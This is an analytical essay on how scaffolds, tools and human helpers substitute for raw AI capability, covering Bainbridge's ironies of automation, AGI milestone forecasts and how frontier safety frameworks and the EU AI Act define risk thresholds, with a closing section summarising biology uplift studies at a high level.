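People who do only the part of a job that a machine cannot do may become worse at that part. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

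People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, and US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. An automatic alarm can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking it has no sound way to tell which of its decisions to reject.

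Taking over is also difficult without recent experience of running the plant. An operator who has been running it by hand knows its current state and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge describes operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to gain this knowledge. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without it, usually when something unusual is happening. Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them manually, and that later operators would never have that experience.

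Recent medical evidence supports her concern about skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study didn't assign AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop, but any loss of skill happened within months.

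Checking a computer's work can even take more effort than the computer saves. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The developers in METR's study were in much the same position 45 years later.

The damage depends on what happens when nobody takes over in time. A robotaxi can usually stop and wait, which is inconvenient but seldom dangerous, while an aircraft has to keep flying. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for failures too fast for a person to handle. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

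Giving one person the hard cases from many machines can keep that person in practice. An operator assigned to one reliable machine may wait years for a serious fault, but a remote assistant who serves 43 cars meets unusual situations 43 times as often as someone watching one. Remote assistants are therefore less likely to lose their skills than safety drivers, though this doesn't help when something has never happened to any car in the fleet. Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual control or practice on simulators, and observed that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training. Companies that assign routine coding to agents have to plan for a similar expense, since junior developers used to learn to review difficult code by writing the easy parts themselves.

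## How milestone forecasts handle substitutes

A forecast of advanced AI usually gives a date for a milestone, and the milestone's definition determines whether a substitute would count. Waymo's robotaxis, which have remote assistants, would meet the milestone of taxis carrying paying passengers without drivers, but not that of cars driving without human help. Forecasters of advanced AI have defined their milestones very differently in this respect.

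### One unified system

Barnett (2020) posed one of the most widely quoted questions about AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the forecasting site Metaculus. A copy on Manifold, under the same title, also gives the full criteria. They require "a single unified software system" that passes four tests. It must hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions when equipped with suitable robotic hands. It must average 90% on a large exam covering many subjects, with at least 75% in each. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

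Two requirements exclude some substitutes. The system must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one of the tests, which rules out most versions of a patchwork AGI. The programming score must also come from the system's first answer to each problem, which rules out a scaffold that makes repeated attempts and checks them with a verifier. However, the rule still allows a reasoning model to do the same search internally, trying and rejecting several solutions before it answers.

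Other requirements have little to do with impact. An AI accountant doesn't have to assemble a model car or pass for human, so AI could take over a large share of office work while the question stayed open.

In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. A year earlier, the median had been in 2033. The median on an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), moved only from 17 October to 3 September 2027 over the same year, although models improved enormously. The question's wording may be part of the reason. One criterion requires a system to score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Today's models can do far harder mathematics, but they train on much of the internet,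 which contains many more than ten SAT exams. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting how strictly Metaculus will apply its rules.

### Unaided machines

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in autumn 2023. They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told them to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

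The plural "machines" allows for several specialised systems working together, and the wording doesn't exclude notes, tools or search. "Unaided" rules out relying on people to fill the gaps. Because the wording says "every task", machines that could do only 95% of tasks wouldn't count, even if they had already transformed the economy.

The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching this milestone by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked a different group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That group's forecast was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps.

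Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. It may be a framing effect, since the second group had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which could have made them more cautious. They may also have been thinking about when companies would adopt the machines, despite the instruction. Or people who picture a whole job may remember parts of it that nobody would list as a task, such as knowing which colleague to ask. If so, the later date may be a better guide to when machines could replace workers, but the survey can't confirm this.

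The forecasts also depend heavily on the format of the question. The answer was 17 years away when the survey asked for the year by which the "every task" milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, but the answers implied 34 years when it asked for the probability by fixed dates.

In 2021, Karnofsky proposed a milestone defined by what a process achieves. PASTA, or "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", means AI that could in effect take over "all of the human activities needed to speed up" progress in science and technology. Any number of systems of any design could qualify, and none would have to pass for human. But AI that scientists used for nine-tenths of their work would not qualify, even if they made discoveries several times as fast. Karnofsky put the chance of something close enough to PASTA at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about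 two-thirds by 2100.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a more recent definition of AGI that is closer to what an employer would ask for. The system must be commercially available and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition sets thresholds for coverage and cost, two of the four measures of a substitute, and doesn't require a single model. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050, and the chance of it happening by 2039 was 25%.

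### Tasks measured in human time

METR's time horizon is a measurement, but many forecasters extrapolate it, and some use a particular value as a milestone. The 50% horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half of the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). It doesn't measure how long the system can run.

METR compares people and AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple version, a system with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task that takes people time *t* with probability

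1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1. The system then completes 80% of three-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes. The 50% horizon is the better guide where someone can check the work, and the seven-minute figure where nobody can.

METR runs models in a scaffold with tools, so its time horizons reflect help from software but not from people. Most of the tasks also have a verifier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts how much this could matter. It predicts that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, 50% horizons will reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, while 90% horizons will be more like hours or days.

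The exact horizon values are uncertain because METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error that large would move a forecast date by only about five months.

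A harder problem is that equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress. Fithian found that going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend to tasks lasting months must assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time as it has so far.

### The automated coder

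The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases one milestone on a company's preferences. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which a company developing AGI "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers than stop using AIs" for software engineering.

Almost any substitute can count towards this milestone. The company may rely on elaborate scaffolds, test suites and a hundred attempts at each problem, because the definition doesn't specify how AI does the work. Even people can fill gaps if they aren't software engineers, so researchers could choose the tasks and check the results.

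The definition compares AI without the engineers to the engineers without AI. A company could reach this milestone and keep its whole staff, because having both might be better than having either alone. The company is also unlikely to have to choose between them, so outsiders must infer which it would pick.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in its summer update. It said the forecasts assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

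The group had previously relied on METR's horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. In April Kokotajlo lowered his own estimate for the 80% horizon from three years to one. The summer update therefore added two other methods, based on revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI. In a simplified form of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, an automated coder corresponds to uplift *U*, and uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the milestone is

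*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

months away. Kokotajlo's median estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which give about 21 months, or spring 2028. Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. The low end of the results from METR's second trial with developers, 1.04, would lengthen it to 44.

All three methods gave similar dates. This only mildly supports the forecast, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced those choices.

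| Milestone | Latest forecast | Do software supports count? | Do people who fill gaps count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI on Metaculus | 8 November 2030 (October 2026) | Only within one unified system | No |
| Every task, AI researchers' survey | 50% by 2047 (autumn 2023) | Yes | No |
| Every occupation, same survey | 50% by 2116 (autumn 2023) | Yes | No |
| PASTA | About 50% by 2060 (2021) | Yes | Hardly at all |
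| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) | Yes, within the cost limit | Not stated |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 (April 2026), slightly earlier since | Yes | Yes, except software engineers |

These dates are forecasts of different events, so a gap between them isn't necessarily a disagreement. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 even if machines still can't do every occupation in 2100.

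### Impact without the milestone

A forecast that treats a milestone as a stand-in for impact can be too early or too late. It is too late if a substitute brings about the impact before the milestone is met.

Mathematics already has an example. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, three years later. Because Alpöge guided the work, a judge who required AI to work unaided could still call the milestone unmet, but mathematicians can use the theorem either way.

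The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to expect something similar on a much larger scale. It rated AI's impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, for a 35% chance of an impact at least as great as agriculture's. Yet their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%). The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other combines two medians. Still, it suggests that some experts expect enormous effects without AGI as the institute defines it.

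### The milestone without impact

In the opposite case, AI meets the milestone but the expected impact doesn't follow. In a 2023 interview, Amodei predicted that within three years an hour's conversation with an AI system would be hard to distinguish from one with a generally well-educated person. Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that the prediction had been right. But Patel was dissatisfied because he had expected such a system to "automate large parts of white-collar work", and it hadn't.

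Patel's expectation was natural, because a person who can converse well for an hour can usually also remember the conversation, follow it up the next week and learn a job. AI systems can converse well without having these other abilities, so conversation stopped being a good sign of them once AI systems could do it.

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and he later said that this had happened at Anthropic and some other companies. He said many people had misunderstood him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He called the share of code "a very weak criterion" and listed later stages in which AI would write all of the code, then do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up computers, and then do all of today's tasks. Even then engineers might move to new, higher-level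 work, so he treated a 90% fall in demand for them as a further stage.

Some forecasters allow for this explicitly. Metaculus asks what the world will look like five years after AGI. The median forecast for annual world economic growth is 7.4%, more than twice the recent rate, but the lower quartile is 3.4%, which would be close to normal. Only 35 people had made this forecast, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion. Economists expect a gradual effect on work. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, their median forecast is that US labour force participation would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55.0% by 2050 in the fastest of three scenarios for AI progress, and to 59.2% in the slowest.

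A forecast that overlooks both early substitutes and slow adoption makes two errors that can partly cancel out. Someone who forecasts AGI in 2032 and expects mass automation the same year may be right about the automation because a substitute came earlier but spread slowly. A correct date therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster's explanation was right.

### How much a substitute changes the odds

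An invented example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose a capability has a 0.3 probability of arriving by a given year. If it doesn't arrive, a substitute is good enough with probability 0.4. Whichever becomes available, companies adopt it widely enough for a large impact with probability 0.8. The probability of impact is then

0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.464.

A forecaster who ignored the substitute would calculate 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, about half the estimate that includes it. In this example, the probability of impact without the capability is 0.224, and that of the capability without impact is 0.06. The first outcome is almost four times as likely as the second, although other inputs could easily reverse this.

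The weak point is the 0.4 chance that the substitute works if the capability fails to arrive, because whatever held back the capability may hold back the substitute too. For example, a lack of good verifiers limits both search and the training of models that reason more reliably.

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of an obstacle that blocks both routes. If the obstacle is absent, the capability arrives with probability 0.6 and the substitute works with probability 0.8, independently, which keeps their overall chances at 0.3 and 0.4. At least one route then succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.46, and the chance of impact is 0.8 × 0.46, or about 0.37. If the capability fails to arrive, the obstacle is now more likely to exist, so the substitute's chance falls from 0.4 to about 0.23.

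If developers respond to slow progress on a capability by putting more effort into substitutes, a substitute may be more likely to succeed when the capability fails.

| Assumption | Chance that the substitute works if the capability doesn't arrive | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 0 | 0.24 |
| Shared obstacle | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Independent routes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Developers shift effort to substitutes | 0.60 | 0.58 |

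Adoption may also differ, since a substitute that needs good records or trained staff could easily spread less widely than the capability itself. If companies adopted the substitute with probability 0.5 and the capability with probability 0.8, and the two routes were independent, the chance of impact would be 0.38 instead of 0.46. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate coverage, obstacles and adoption for the particular substitute, rather than add a fixed bonus for substitutes in general.

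### Forecasting abilities or effects

Milestones based on abilities have advantages. Forecasters can agree on a test in advance, and its organisers can make it harder to game by keeping the questions secret or, as Metaculus does, by refusing to count the best of several answers. A forecast that resolves clearly also lets people learn who forecasts well. But both of the errors above remain possible even when everyone agrees that the system has passed.

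Effect-based milestones count every substitute automatically. Revenue is the easiest effect to measure. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Customers rarely spend that much on a system that only does well on tests. But the AI Futures Project notes that revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. A company that kept its best model for its own research could have a large effect on the world and earn nothing from that model.

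Counting the tasks that AI performs measures the work more directly, but the choice of unit can mislead. In the dispute about lines of code, Patel pointed out that by this measure compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, write all of the world's software.

Many forecasters care most about AI's effect on the pace of research, which is one of the hardest effects for outsiders to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's central estimate as roughly twice the earlier pace, with an interval from about 1.3 times, which would be a useful improvement, to 3 times, which would be a dramatic change. METR thought AI was probably responsible for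 most of the speed-up, but separating its effect from that of extra computing power requires judgement. People can also disagree about whether progress has already reached a stated pace. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its own standard for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

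The largest effects forecast for AI are also the most vaguely defined. The world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, during the Industrial Revolution, and about 30-fold between 1940 and 2020. By that measure, computers may already have accompanied a bigger change than steam engines did, although nobody can say how much of the growth they caused. A forecast that AI will be "as important as the Industrial Revolution" can't be judged until someone chooses a numerical threshold and a way to estimate AI's share of the change.

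Forecasts of impact are better when they predict the effect directly and use abilities as evidence for it. The forecaster can then give separate probabilities for the capability and for each substitute, as in the example above. A clear ability test is usually more useful for comparing models or testing forecasters' skill. Asking about both the effect and the ability would be especially informative, because people would have to state how likely they think the effect is if the ability never arrives.

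### High scores and normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which people will adopt gradually and keep under control, as they did with electricity and the internet. On this view, the second error is the more common one. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, described what the two camps agree on for the years before any strong AGI. Both expected models to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. They expected rare and varied mistakes to keep AI out of work that demands great reliability, so high scores would not amount to automation. They still expected an economic impact comparable to the internet's.

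Evidence from 2026 supports the warning about scores. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks that software can check. But when the models had to design new evaluations for AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work.

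Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They found that more than half of the executives' companies had invested in AI, though many smaller companies were only beginning. Productivity gains were positive but varied between sectors. These results are consistent with gradual adoption, but the survey is from March and doesn't cover the effects of models released since then.

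The argument is weaker as a prediction about when automation will come. Verifiers such as Lean and helpers such as Waymo's remote assistants exist to deal with rare failures, so an AI system whose errors rule it out for a job when it works alone may still be usable with support. The normal technology view is therefore most convincing for work where nobody can easily check the results and no helper can step in.

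### Extrapolating from present abilities

Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that AI will keep its present strengths and weaknesses. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil 2025, Epoch AI) gives several examples. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well where programmers could specify the rules, just before machine learning made written rules unnecessary for many tasks. Later that decade, when most successful systems made predictions from labelled data, a popular book described AI as a way to lower the cost of prediction. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among AI's most prominent uses by 2025.

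Erdil applies the same criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Saving about 15% on each raises productivity in those tasks by roughly 18%, and 4.6% of 18% is about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better language model but expects AI to gain entirely new abilities within the decade. Substitutes would also increase the 4.6% share, because they can make a task automatable, or cheap enough to automate, before the model itself is good enough.

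Erdil's alternative is to ask how difficult a task is in itself, with the human brain as proof that a solution exists. Erdil argues that developers already have enough computing power to match what a brain uses over 30 years of learning, but lack an equally good learning method. Erdil treats the computing needed to discover such a method as equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, between what developers have already spent and an upper limit for evolution. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover about a fifth of that range. Erdil halves this to account for the chance that the model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil suggests that the true figure is significantly higher because developers could make up for a worse method with more computing.

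Developments in 2026 mostly support the warning, at least for abilities. In January, when the best measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra thought her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated progress that spring. Its median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

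Evidence on the economy is much thinner. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, most of which are still to come, and faster progress on software tasks doesn't show that economic output will rise as a result. Erdil's warning about extrapolating from present abilities also applies to forecasts based on substitutes, such as those that work out which jobs today's scaffolds could cover. New abilities may make those scaffolds unnecessary, as happened with the specialised harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, or allow substitutes that nobody has thought of yet.

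## How risk thresholds handle substitutes

An AI company that overlooks a substitute in its safety rules may release a dangerous model without the precautions it promised. Twelve companies had published such rules by 2025, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to them. Most of the rules name an ability, so their writers have to decide whether a model counts as having it when tools, repeated attempts or human helpers supply part of it.

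### Trigger, test and required measure

A threshold has three parts. The trigger is a level of ability or risk. The test is the evidence a company uses to decide whether a model has reached that level. The required measure is what the company must then do, such as guarding the model's weights better or delaying its release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this structure as an "if-then" relationship and compares it with risk management in aviation and nuclear power. A threshold can miss a substitute because the trigger excludes it or because nobody tries it during testing.

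OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two risk thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. One trigger for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is a "tool-augmented model" that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them "without human intervention". This trigger covers what a model can do with tools, but not what it can do only with people guiding the attack.

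In early August, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then restricted network and tool access, strengthened the protection of the weights, monitored Astra's agents and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. Four weeks later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level "with the right tools and access", and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. If the company had waited for this confirmation, Astra would have spent those four weeks under weaker controls.

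### Rules about automated AI research

The wording matters most in the rules on AI research, which Anthropic has rewritten several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained two triggers. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to protect the model better against theft and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The higher trigger was AI progress at twice its average rate from 2018 to 2024.

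Anthropic's testers could give a model tools and a scaffold, but "fully" meant that people could not help it. Suppose a laboratory has ten junior researchers, each running one project. A model can do nine-tenths of the work on a project, but a person has to step in whenever an experiment goes wrong in an unfamiliar way. If switching between projects takes no time, the ten researchers can now run 100 projects. The laboratory has gained the output of 90 extra researchers, but the model hasn't reached the trigger because it can't do even one junior researcher's job alone.

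The test was also hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower trigger, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would have liked (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 policy had a simpler check, which allowed Anthropic to rule out both triggers if a model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That check was no longer useful because METR's rough estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours.

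The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces both triggers with a single threshold that a model can reach in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost. The plural "models" allows many agents to share the work, and the cost limit excludes a system that matches the staff only by using enormous amounts of computing. But the models are now compared with the whole research staff instead of one beginner, and they still fail this test if there is a single step that only people can do.

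The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, to which any mixture of people, agents and tools can contribute. Overall capabilities must improve twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in any long period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the change, and likely that progress will accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if computing and better methods together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubled progress would bring an 81-fold gain, because one year would bring two ordinary years' progress.

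Anthropic added an exception in July that can hide a large substitution. Suppose progress without AI's help slows from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise be, but the threshold isn't crossed because the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway self-improvement, and that the slowdown could go on cancelling AI's contribution. This is a reasonable way to define a runaway process, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without triggering extra precautions.

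OpenAI uses a much more inclusive trigger for its High level of self-improvement. The model's impact must be "equivalent to" giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. The model does not have to work alone. The laboratory with 100 projects would almost certainly qualify, since each of its researchers has gained more than one assistant's output. The obligation is also lighter, because reaching the High level requires only stronger security.

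OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or much faster progress sustained for several months. A generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, would have to take a fifth as long as in 2024, or about four weeks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months count as "several". It also argues that the trigger is too permissive, because if "several" means three, OpenAI could make 15 months' worth of progress at its 2024 pace before it had to stop. It proposes halting development instead when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. That threshold would be easier to check, but it is again a test of what a model can do in a scaffold, without people.

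### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European Union

Google DeepMind calls its triggers critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of its rules, published in September 2025, as an expansion of the risks covered. Like Anthropic, the company has two triggers for AI research. AI reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. It reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. An assistant that still needs supervision can reach the acceleration level but not the automation level.

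Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a highly damaging biological weapon, and then describes scenarios that could lead to them. Meta rates a model as high risk, and doesn't release it, if the model gives someone significant uplift towards carrying out a scenario. It rates a model as critical, and stops development, if the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. People are part of every scenario, so their help counts. But the word "uniquely" creates a different gap, because Meta could argue that a model isn't critical if another company's model would enable the same attack.

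The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, which makes it the easiest trigger to apply, but it doesn't reflect tools, helpers or anything else people add after training. If a scaffold gives a gain equivalent to five times the training compute, which is within the range of the 2023 estimates described earlier, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with 10²⁵ but still fall below the threshold.

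The Act allows for this in part. A developer whose model is above the line can argue that it is not dangerous, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line, taking into account the model's autonomy, tools and number of users. The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further: companies that sign it must analyse risk scenarios, test models with the skill and resources a likely misuser would have, and update their reports if new tools or more computing per answer materially change what a model can do. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices meet this code and California's law, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its main set of rules.

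| Trigger | Do tools count? | Do many agents count? | Does help from people count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: one junior researcher's work | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic, 2026: the whole research staff's work | Yes, within the cost limit | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, 2026: doubled AI progress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, High: an assistant for every researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical: attacks on many secure systems | Yes | Not stated | No |
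| Google DeepMind: a research team's work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind: accelerated AI progress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta: uplift towards a catastrophic scenario | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ training operations | No | No | No |

None of these triggers mentions repeated attempts. Such attempts count automatically when the trigger is an effect, such as faster progress, because it doesn't matter how many tries the progress took. Under the EU's presumption, attempts made after training don't count. For the other triggers, whether repeated attempts count depends on how testers run the model.

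### Biology thresholds and uplift studies

Rules about biological weapons have to take people into account, because an attacker would use the model as a helper. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team that includes people with recent doctorates could use the model to achieve what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The model doesn't have to be such a specialist or work without the team. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology either by enabling an expert to create a dangerous new threat or by completing the work with tools and no human intervention.

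Researchers can estimate this kind of help with an uplift study, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. If a share *p*₁ succeeds with AI and *p*₀ without it, the relative uplift is *p*₁/*p*₀. A model's test score shows whether it can produce a correct answer. An uplift study also captures whether people ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer and can use a correct one, so it is closer to the consequence a safety rule should prevent.

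Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which specialists then graded. The comparison group used the internet and scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5x. Partly because of this result, Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping people with basic scientific training, and it released the model with stronger protections. However, the trial measured the quality of written plans, and someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out.

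A larger trial tested practical work and found no significant benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site followed 153 novices who spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, attempting tasks that together represented a virology workflow. Four of the 77 people with access to language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated an uplift of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

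*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on difficult biology questions answered at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer.

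These results are compatible because the tasks were different. Language models help people a lot with answering questions and writing plans, but less, or less measurably, with practical work. On SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. From that score alone, a reader might have expected novices using models of the same period to do far better in the laboratory than Active Site found.

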